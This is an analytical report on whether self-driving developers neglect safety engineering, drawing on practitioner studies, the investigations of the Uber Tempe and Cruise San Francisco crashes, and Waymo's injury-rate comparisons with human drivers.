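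Neural networks improved dramatically after 2008, and according to Stilgoe, developers came to see driving as a "solvable problem" given enough data and computing power. In 2015, Elon Musk called it almost solved. Machine learning needs a tightly defined task and a measure of success, so developers divided driving into subtasks they could score. Stilgoe compares the result to a game. Safety is harder to define and score because people disagree about what a car is for and which risks are worth taking.

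Some developers objected to this framing. The founder of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, argued that a single end-to-end network could do well on average and still fail in rare situations that people can handle. Mobileye preferred separate subsystems for pedestrians, lanes and signs. The company had a commercial interest in this argument, since Tesla had just replaced Mobileye's system with its own software on Nvidia hardware.

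The contests explain where the early leaders came from better than they explain how companies work now. Cruise, a robotaxi company founded in 2013, had around 900 engineers by 2021, and contest veterans can have made up only a small share of them. Stilgoe's evidence is also mostly about Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. It comes from public statements, official investigations and online discussions, so it shows more about how leaders described the problem than about how their engineers dealt with hazards.

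### Replacing the driver as the safety measure

Many developers believed that removing the human driver would itself make roads safer. Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving project, called the driver "the least reliable part of the car" in 2015. More than a million people die on the world's roads each year, so if self-driving software could prevent many of these deaths, every delay would mean more people died. When journalists criticised Tesla after the fatal Autopilot crash of 2016, Elon Musk told one of them to "do the math" and estimated that Autopilot would save about half a million people a year if everyone had it.

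In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the engineer Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, criticises the common claim by supporters of self-driving cars that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. The figure comes from NHTSA, which warned that the driver's error was only the last event in a chain and should not be interpreted as the cause. Bad lighting or poor road design may also have contributed.

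Cummings argues that self-driving cars move human error from driving to building the software. In March 2023, for example, a Cruise car drove into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise blamed a faulty model that had used the dimensions of a normal bus to estimate where the back of the articulated bus would be. The model had also rejected lidar data that detected the bus correctly.

Even if drivers really were the only cause of 94 in every 100 crashes, the figure would not show that a particular self-driving car is safer. Suppose the car eliminates all 94 but its software causes x new ones over the same distance. The total is then:

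6 + x

The car is safer than human drivers only if x is below 94. Nobody can work out x from statistics about human drivers, but fault forecasting is an attempt to estimate it.

Stilgoe adds that people reasonably care about more than the total. They know flying is safer than driving but still expect investigators to explain every airliner crash.

Company leaders clearly and often made the argument about replacing drivers, but none of the practitioner studies measured how many engineers accept it or whether it has led any team to skip a hazard analysis.

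### Training, hiring and recognition

Data scientists, who build and train models, usually have a different education from software engineers. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes data science courses as focusing on statistics, algorithms and training models, typically with a fixed dataset and without building a whole system. Software engineering courses deal more with building systems and making trade-offs between competing qualities when money and information are limited.

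Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations, including 23 who worked mainly on machine learning and nine mainly on software engineering. Collaboration was especially difficult when teams divided up a product's requirements, agreed on the quality and quantity of training data, or combined the data scientists' work with the rest of the software. One eight-person team trained a model for a health product first and then built the product around it. At another organisation, a small team delegated model development to four data scientists at a different company. Data scientists working at a separate company could easily know very little about how the product might hurt someone.

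These findings are about AI teams in general, and they cover software engineers rather than safety engineers. A software engineer may know no more about hazard analysis than a data scientist.

There is hardly any direct evidence on who learns hazard analysis. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed one university instructor who taught fault trees in a course on AI software engineering, but saw no evidence that students used them in their later work. Most machine-learning courses plausibly leave out hazard analysis, but one interview isn't enough to establish that.

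Safety engineers, in turn, often know little about machine learning. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 49 practitioners from safety-critical industries in the summer of 2017. Twenty worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace. Eight knew nothing about machine learning, 25 had a basic awareness of it, and nobody claimed to be an expert. Although 29 expected safety-critical machine learning to be important to their organisations, only ten thought their organisations were well prepared to check it. The researchers recruited respondents through their own network and LinkedIn, so the proportions may not be typical, and much may have changed since 2017.

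Borg and colleagues also held six workshops with experts from the Swedish car and truck industry, including staff from Volvo. The group's example was a camera system that detects animals. If the system missed an animal, the vehicle might hit it, and if the system detected one that wasn't there, the vehicle might brake and cause a rear-end collision.

The experts could not settle some basic questions about applying ISO 26262 to such a system, including whether a neural network counted as a software unit or a larger component, whether they could treat a missed animal like a hardware failure, and how much testing would count as complete. They all wanted the network to be robust, but in discussion they often used the word to mean little more than "something you can trust". They could have given a machine-learning engineer few instructions.

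Career incentives may widen the divide. Borg and colleagues compare deep learning research to the Wild West, and write that impressive applications bring more fame than better engineering practices. This is their judgement, not a survey result, though it fits the heavy use of benchmarks in machine-learning papers. Nahar and colleagues recommend that organisations treat engineering work as a key contribution, which suggests that some do not. Neither group compared promotions or pay.

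Status within a team can also matter. A systems engineer told Martelaro and colleagues that other engineers might withhold details from a safety team because they did not consider it "technical enough". Another interviewee said a designer colleague was usually left out of conversations about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

Some companies reward people for finding hazards. One interviewee's former employer paid a bonus to anyone who had reported a potential failure that later happened. This incentive is a little odd, because an employee whose warning led to a repair that prevented the failure might get nothing.

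### Days to release, years to revise a standard

Carmakers have traditionally tested a car in private and sold it as a finished product, knowing that a defect could mean a recall or a lawsuit. Software companies expect to keep changing their products after selling them. In *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (Issues in Science and Technology), Stilgoe connects this habit to Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for "disruption" and points out that occasional software crashes matter much less when the software isn't controlling two tons of metal. In 2016, Tesla described Autopilot as being in a public beta phase. By the time NHTSA reported on that year's fatal crash, wireless updates had changed the system markedly.

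Mohamed Elshenawy, who ran engineering at Cruise, described a similarly fast pace in *Cruise Engineers Balance Safety With Experimentation in the Pursuit of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dol, 2021). Elshenawy said engineers could safely take an idea into production in days, wanted more failed experiments than successful ones, and spoke of a shift towards "ML-native" companies.

Other parts of the interview would sound familiar to a safety engineer. Elshenawy said that before a company's safety failure, somebody usually knew about the problem but did not get the right information to the right people. Cruise had designed its release process to prevent this. The interview appeared on a jobs website two years before Cruise's serious crash in 2023, so it is better evidence of what the company wanted recruits to value than of whether a warning could stop a release.

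Safety standards change far more slowly than machine learning does. The first two editions of ISO 26262 came out seven years apart. Borg and colleagues explain that a standard collects the best established practices, so it inevitably lags behind research.

A hazard analysis can be useless if the software changes faster than engineers can analyze it. If a team releases new software every week and a hazard review takes a month, the results describe a version that is four releases old. Martelaro and colleagues interviewed one person who had developed a new hazard analysis method and tried it at a company. The company liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's timeline. Another interviewee said that as soon as you finish reviewing the work, you have to start again.

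Only one of the eight interviewees described a formal process that their company tracked, and it had trouble keeping up with development. The interviewees included the safety lead at a large self-driving company, but the researchers don't say which of these remarks, if any, came from that person.

Speed is probably the best supported of these explanations, because it appears in evidence about both driving and AI teams in general. But machine learning doesn't force a company to release software quickly. Cadillac delayed its Super Cruise driver-assistance feature, and a spokesman said the company would not release it "just to hit a date" or test it on customers.

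### Competition for money and secrecy about failures

Self-driving companies need investors long before they have many passengers. Stilgoe argues that companies whose investors expect results within a few years must exaggerate their progress and play down the difficulties. A good hazard analysis can be unwelcome in such a company because it lists reasons the car isn't ready. It may also create a legal problem, and Martelaro and colleagues report that some organisations avoid looking for hazards so they can't later be blamed for having known about them.

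Cummings expects companies to cut corners to reach the market quickly unless they face enough regulation and clear industry standards. Cummings saw the industry unusually closely while working at NHTSA, but supports this point with crashes attributed in the essay to faulty software. The faults in the software don't show that anyone skipped a check to save time. Competition can also make a company more careful, because one serious crash can wipe out an investment.

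The effect of competition on secrecy is better documented. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations in 2023 about why self-driving companies rarely share their records of crashes and near misses. Half were from the traditional car industry and half from specialists in automated driving. They agreed that sharing would help everyone, and one complained about the number of test cars repeatedly collecting the same data in the San Francisco Bay Area.

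But they also saw knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage. They feared that the data would reveal how their companies define a dangerous event and build their models, and where those models fail. Even sharing data within one company could be political.

Aviation has incident reporting systems with standard formats and a promise not to punish people for reporting, and competing airlines learn from the same incidents. Stilgoe calls the situation in self-driving cars a "privatization of learning". If every developer keeps its near misses secret, each has to discover the same hazards for itself, such as a wheelchair user behind a parked van.

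In the interviews, an engineering manager described fault removal as a cycle of reviewing the images a model had failed on, finding out why it failed, adding similar images to the training data, and testing again.

Another interviewee's team had reasoned backwards from an injury, much as an analyst does with a fault tree. A cyclist or motorcyclist in a serious collision would probably end up lying on the ground, so the team searched its data for people lying on the ground. Sandhaus and colleagues did not ask about hazard analysis, so their interviews don't show that nobody was doing it.

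### Whom the researchers asked

The four studies differ a great deal in whom they reached and what they wanted to know.

| Study | Evidence | Field | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | Six workshops | Cars and trucks | Checking neural networks |
| Borg and colleagues | 49 survey responses | Safety-critical industries, including 20 people in automotive | Checking machine learning |
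| Nahar and colleagues | 45 interviews | AI products in general | Data scientists working with software engineers |
| Martelaro and colleagues | 8 interviews | Mostly AI in general, with one safety lead from a self-driving company | Hazard analysis |
| Sandhaus and colleagues | 12 interviews | Self-driving cars | Sharing crash and near-miss data |

None of these studies compared machine-learning engineers and safety engineers at the same robotaxi company. The most relevant one, by Martelaro and colleagues, is also the smallest. They approached 37 people and interviewed eight, two of whom asked to see the questions first. People who agree to talk about hazard analysis probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so practice elsewhere could be worse than these interviews suggest.

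*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani et al., 2022), an interview study of responsible machine learning in general, considers FMEA and STPA. It argues that safety methods provide a strong basis for managing risk because learned systems are so entangled with their surroundings and with society. This argument gives the two groups a reason to work together, but the study isn't evidence about car companies.

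Recent research inside the car industry is narrower. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) covers requirements for perception software. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) covers practitioners' experience of data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training and makes a model look better than it is.

### What machine-learning teams object to

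Machine-learning engineers have some good reasons to be wary of hazard analysis, including its slow paperwork. The people Martelaro and colleagues interviewed mostly tracked hazards in spreadsheets, which someone has to update by hand and which make it difficult to trace a hazard as the system changes. One interviewee's company knew about specialist software but wouldn't pay for it, and the interviewee thought the software was "clunky".

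Engineers also complain that hazard analysis may not change the product. A consultant said that some organisations carried it out mainly to placate newer staff. Rae and other safety researchers, cited by Martelaro and colleagues, also question the usefulness of some hazard analysis methods and suggest that professionals use them mostly because regulations require it. Machine-learning engineers can measure their own progress, for example as a one-fifth drop in a detector's misses, so they can reasonably ask what the analysis has achieved.

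The remaining complaint is that hazard analysis assumes a fixed specification. One interviewee said a team should ideally analyse safety at the start, but can't always do so while it is still finding out what the technology can do. Interviewees also found it hard to trace problems inside learned components.

All eight engineers interviewed considered it important to think about hazards, and they objected mainly to the available methods.

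Research on checking machine learning had not helped much. Borg and colleagues reviewed 64 papers and found that none of the proposed solutions dealt with specifying requirements or integrating learned and conventional components. Academic researchers mostly proposed mathematical proofs, control theory and probabilistic methods. The 49 practitioners surveyed were more interested in simulated test cases, which 18 of them called extremely promising.

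Aerospace engineers had already met the problem of changing specifications. Between 2002 and 2007, researchers published many papers on neural networks for flight controllers that adapt during use. A 2006 book from a NASA-sponsored project concluded that engineers could not develop such networks in the traditional single pass from specification to test, and had to build checks into each round of training. It also recommended tracking the training data and the network's architecture as part of the design. Borg and colleagues urged carmakers to learn from this work. Flight controllers must meet strict safety standards, so the people training those networks had a strong reason to involve safety engineers from the start.

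## What did the investigations of the Uber and Cruise crashes find?

Crash investigators see logs, policies and staff records that companies rarely show to interviewers. Two crashes have led to long public reports on self-driving developers. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had just hit, then dragged her along the street.

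### Tempe: the last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the fullest account of the Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame.

Shortly before 10 pm on 18 March, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road. An operator sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

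The software then had to predict where she would go. It used an object's earlier positions and a "goal" based on the label it had given the object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was usually given the goal of continuing in that lane. If the software couldn't identify an object, it labelled it "other", gave it no goal, and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new.

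| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
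| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman's successive positions showed her walking across the road towards the car's lane, but Uber's software kept discarding the earlier ones. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and even with that label it might not have predicted that she would cross. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a pedestrian's movement, and only if the label stayed the same for long enough.

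At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held off braking for one second, as designed, which Uber called action suppression. Uber was worried about false alarms, and the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

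After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually, as it did 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator started steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing action suppression, the most startling part of the design, would not have prevented the collision by itself. To avoid the pedestrian, the software needed to predict her path sooner. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³, would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 22 mph.

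The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake unit couldn't choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

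### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she was looking down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with one second left. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time.

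The NTSB listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors. The company had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators ineffectively, and had no adequate way to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

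The operator's distraction and the company's failings are connected, because Uber relied on the operator to handle the emergencies its software couldn't. Decades of research on automation complacency show that people are poor at monitoring automated systems, especially when those systems rarely fail.

Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Its test cars used to carry two people, one watching the road and the other taking notes on the software. In autumn 2017, the company gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban, and they retrained nine and fired nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had driven the route 73 times and won a performance award.

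The Uber group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan, and nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. These findings are much more direct evidence of a gap than the surveys and interviews with practitioners.

### What Uber changed

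Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a chime sounded and a supervisor received a report.

Engineers moved Uber's radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. They removed action suppression and let the software brake to make a collision less severe, even when it couldn't prevent one. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross at any point along the road. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

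The company also created a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, and hired people with long experience in safety management to run it. Any employee could now ask to stop testing because of a safety concern. A full safety management system was due by 2024.

The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but in 2019 it could say only that they had begun to address the problems. Uber agreed to sell the group to Aurora, another self-driving developer, in December 2020, well before the safety management system was due. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression, but its cars were by then driving much more slowly than they had in Tempe. The reforms are therefore better evidence of what Uber had been missing than of how well the replacements worked.

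### Could Uber have known?

A hazard analysis could have found several of these problems. An engineer doing FMEA on the perception software might have listed "the label keeps changing" as a failure mode and seen from the design that the software would lose the object's earlier positions, assume it was standing still, and not slow the car. An engineer using STPA would look for situations where a late braking command is unsafe, and action suppression delayed braking by design.

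A fault tree could have shown the value of Volvo's emergency braking. Suppose Uber's software fails to react to somebody crossing. This operator was looking down 34 percent of the time, so there would be about a one in three chance that she wasn't watching either. If Volvo's system were on and failed to prevent 3 collisions out of 20, as in the simulations, the chance that all the defences failed would be:

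0.34 × 0.15 ≈ 0.05, or about 1 in 20

This is only an illustration, because the figures come from one operator's drive and simulations of one crossing, and multiplying them assumes that the failures are independent. Uber didn't have these figures before the crash, but it could have estimated the operator's attention from its own recordings and tested Volvo's braking on a closed course.

Hindsight makes some of this look easier than it was. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels. No pedestrian injuries had been recorded on that stretch of road in ten years, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents during automated driving, another vehicle had hit Uber's car. A hazard analysis would have produced a long list of other dangers, and Uber would have had to choose which to fix first without knowing which one would lead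 to a death.

But Uber knew that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The people who designed the training had identified the hazard, but the software still had no goal for these pedestrians. As with the early missiles, different people were responsible for different parts, and no one made sure that the parts together dealt with the problem.

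Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. He pointed out that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70 percent between intersections. So there is a strong case that Uber should have analysed the risk of pedestrians crossing in the dark between intersections, even if nobody could have foreseen this particular crash.

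### San Francisco: the first impact

There is no comparable NTSB report on the Cruise crash. The main evidence comes from two investigations Cruise itself commissioned. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and its owner General Motors, examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, examined the technical causes. Cruise (2024) submitted both reports to the California Public Utilities Commission.

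Neither report examined Cruise's safety engineering. Quinn Emanuel left the assessment of the company's safety processes to people with technical expertise, and Exponent put Cruise's "overall safety systems, culture, and technology" outside its scope. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the two reports' timelines and drew safety lessons from them.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she took to cross its lane, because its learned prediction model forecast that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived.

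That forecast was correct, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. From 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the paths it predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The software did not account for this possibility when it planned the Cruise car's path. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's lane, and the Nissan's driver fled.

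By then the Cruise car was tracking her only intermittently. It began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact, after detecting something ahead, and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before hitting her.

According to Exponent, the car could have avoided her completely if it had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. Koopman therefore argues that it had enough time to stop. But she landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before contact, so the software would have had to react instantly.

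Even a short delay makes a large difference. If a car that could have stopped just in time brakes τ seconds too late, it travels an extra vτ metres first and hits the person at a speed of about:

u = √(2avτ)

The car was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 metres per second). If the brakes slow it at 7 m/s², a delay of 0.2 seconds gives an impact at about 11 mph. The actual delay was about half a second, and the same calculation then gives 17 mph, close to the recorded speed. A faster reaction might well have reduced the pedestrian's injuries even if it couldn't have prevented the collision.

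The software would have had more time if it had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Exponent's summary says that contact "may not have been avoidable" even then, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 0.78 seconds. Exponent also estimates that a human driver would need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, so most people would probably have hit her too.

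Driving more slowly would have helped more than reacting faster. By a rough calculation from the speeds in the reports, a car that had stayed at 13.5 mph after the woman left its lane would have been about 13 metres away when she landed back in it, instead of 6.5. It could have taken more than a second to react and still stopped. As with the parked van, a hazard analysis could set a speed limit for passing somebody stranded in traffic. Koopman adds that accelerating towards her while she was in the crosswalk may have broken a California traffic rule.

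### The 20-foot drag

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after it hit the woman, with her underneath it. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later.

After a collision, Cruise's software chose its response based partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact had occurred. According to Exponent's report, the car should have made an emergency stop and remained there. But the software located the impact using the object's last tracked position. The car's body hid all but the woman's raised leg from the lidar, and the tracked position was wrong. The software therefore recorded a side impact, for which the response was to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map prevented the software from recognising this.

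The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but its wheels were turning at different speeds, and the software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. A side camera had her lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

The pullover was meant to achieve a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that, despite its name, this does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

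Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The misjudged impact was therefore mostly what ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency, although the map error fits that description less easily.

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, while it was still dragging the pedestrian. Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the company could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for the staff's confirmation or by keeping a safety driver on board.

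In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars because it could make them pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still. NHTSA was already investigating whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians, and had found two public reports of the cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### How Cruise responded

Cruise first classified the crash as a minor collision and took two hours to upgrade it. The company had a written plan for serious incidents, but one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". They focused instead on correcting news reports that didn't mention the Nissan.

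By the next morning, more than 100 employees had learned about the dragging. Cruise met with several regulators and city officials that day but did not mention it. Staff played, or tried to play, a full video and expected questions, but internet problems interrupted some of the meetings. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

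Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that staff had deliberately misled the regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, is harsher about Cruise's dealings with the press, arguing that the company misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. Smith also criticises people who describe the crash without mentioning the human driver who hit the woman first and fled.

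Cruise's decision not to ground its fleet that day is stronger evidence about its safety culture than the dispute over the video. According to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise's safety and engineering teams raised the question of grounding the fleet, and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer said no. Vogt called the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall safety record.

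That record was too short to settle the matter. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles, and this was its first pedestrian injury. By the same calculation as for test fleets, one injury in five million miles is consistent with a true rate of nearly one per million miles. People at Cruise could recognise a hazard and raise it with senior management, but they evidently could not stop the cars themselves.

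Vogt later resigned. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff. General Motors ended Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024 by withdrawing its funding. Koopman thinks Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging did more than the crash itself to force the company to suspend its service in 2023.

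### Could Cruise have known?

The dragging would have been easier to anticipate than the first impact. An analyst could have started a fault tree with "the car moves while a person is underneath it". The tree would apply however the person got there, so the analyst wouldn't have needed to foresee the collision with the Nissan. One branch would have been "the software gets the location of the impact wrong", and an engineer who knew where the lidar was mounted could have identified the blind spot near the bumper.

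Cruise employees used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. They had a point about the tracking, since few engineers would have designed a test for that. But the software already treated any object the car hit, other than a vehicle or something large, as a vulnerable road user. That was enough information to justify keeping the car still, even without the person's exact location.

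Staying still is also risky because a stopped robotaxi can block a fire engine. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier stoppages may have influenced the design. A hazard analysis would have had to consider both dangers. Waiting a few seconds for remote staff would have reduced the danger to the pedestrian while adding little to any delay for a fire engine.

Criticism of the acceleration depends more on hindsight. The prediction was correct, and many human drivers would probably also have sped up as the woman left their lane. A car that slowed for everyone in a neighbouring lane might be impractical in a busy city. But she was standing in live traffic, which is unusual enough to justify a special rule.

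### Machine learning, written rules or management?

Errors in perception contributed to both crashes. Uber's software kept reclassifying the woman, and Cruise's lost track of a person it had been following for more than half a minute. The NTSB doesn't specify which parts of Uber's perception software were learned, and Exponent's public report is heavily redacted, so it is hard to say how much machine learning contributed to these errors. Better perception might have prevented the Uber crash and kept the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian.

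Both companies knew that perception would sometimes fail, and their design rules made the failures much more dangerous. Uber designed its software to discard an object's history whenever the object got a new label, and to wait a second before braking hard. Cruise's design let a car that had hit a person move again without human approval. Changing these rules didn't require a breakthrough in machine learning, and Uber changed its own within nine months of its crash.

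The reports contain little evidence that either crash happened because engineers were chasing benchmark scores, but the investigators didn't study how the teams chose their measures of success, so they can't rule it out. The closest link to machine-learning practice is Uber's use of action suppression. Its software raised false alarms, so the company delayed braking and relied on a human operator. This made the ride smoother, but it also affected the safety of the whole car, and Uber had no safety department to review the decision.

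Management's responsibility is clearest at Uber, which removed the second operator and had no dedicated safety manager. It is harder to judge at Cruise, which had much of what Uber lacked. Cruise had a safety team, a safety management system, a ranking of malfunctions by how well the car could still drive, and collision responses based on the likelihood of injury. These methods may not have covered the right hazards, or the people responsible for them may have had too little authority. Koopman warns that both reports may present Cruise as favourably as possible, so its internal problems could have been worse than they appear.

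Luu sees the Cruise report as evidence of a clash between technology companies and safety-critical industries. Luu thinks the conduct that Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most. This is one engineer's impression, but if it is right, some of what critics attribute to machine-learning culture comes from the culture of the software industry as a whole.

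Investigators examined Uber and Cruise this closely because each company's car had badly hurt someone. Another developer with the same weaknesses might have avoided a serious crash so far by luck. It would not have faced a comparable investigation, and its crash statistics might look good.

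## Does a low crash rate show that the gap has closed?

The critics have to explain Waymo's low injury rate. If the company neglected safety engineering the way Uber did, one might expect its cars to injure people often.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

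| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are derived from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are rough calculations from those counts, with the human figure taken as exact.

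Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference between three serious crashes and 58, even though three is a small number. The results for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two there, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15 percent of the time.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where 404 were expected, and 7 with pedestrians, where 93 were expected. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48 percent below the expected number, at 88 instead of 169, and made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these figures don't show how often another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car.

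### Is the comparison fair?

Robotaxi companies must report even minor contact that causes damage, while human drivers do not report many of their crashes to the police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

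The crash figures for human drivers come from police records in the same counties, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. They can't be matched to Waymo's driving by time of day. They also include drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars, so beating them is easier than beating a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Nobody has good figures for how many miles attentive drivers travel, so Waymo can't calculate a comparable crash rate for them.

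Insurance claims help account for the age of the cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all drivers and 90 percent lower than for people driving recent models.

Airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes did. A robotaxi's airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, so this is evidence against another objection, that injury crashes fell because empty robotaxis have nobody inside to injure.

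Waymo's own staff did much of this research, although journals have peer-reviewed the methods. Outsiders can check a good deal of it by looking up the crash reports and redoing the calculation, because Waymo publishes its miles by area and the identification numbers of the reports it filed with NHTSA. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, which requires no mileage data. This method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, but its results on intersection and single-vehicle crashes are consistent with Waymo's.

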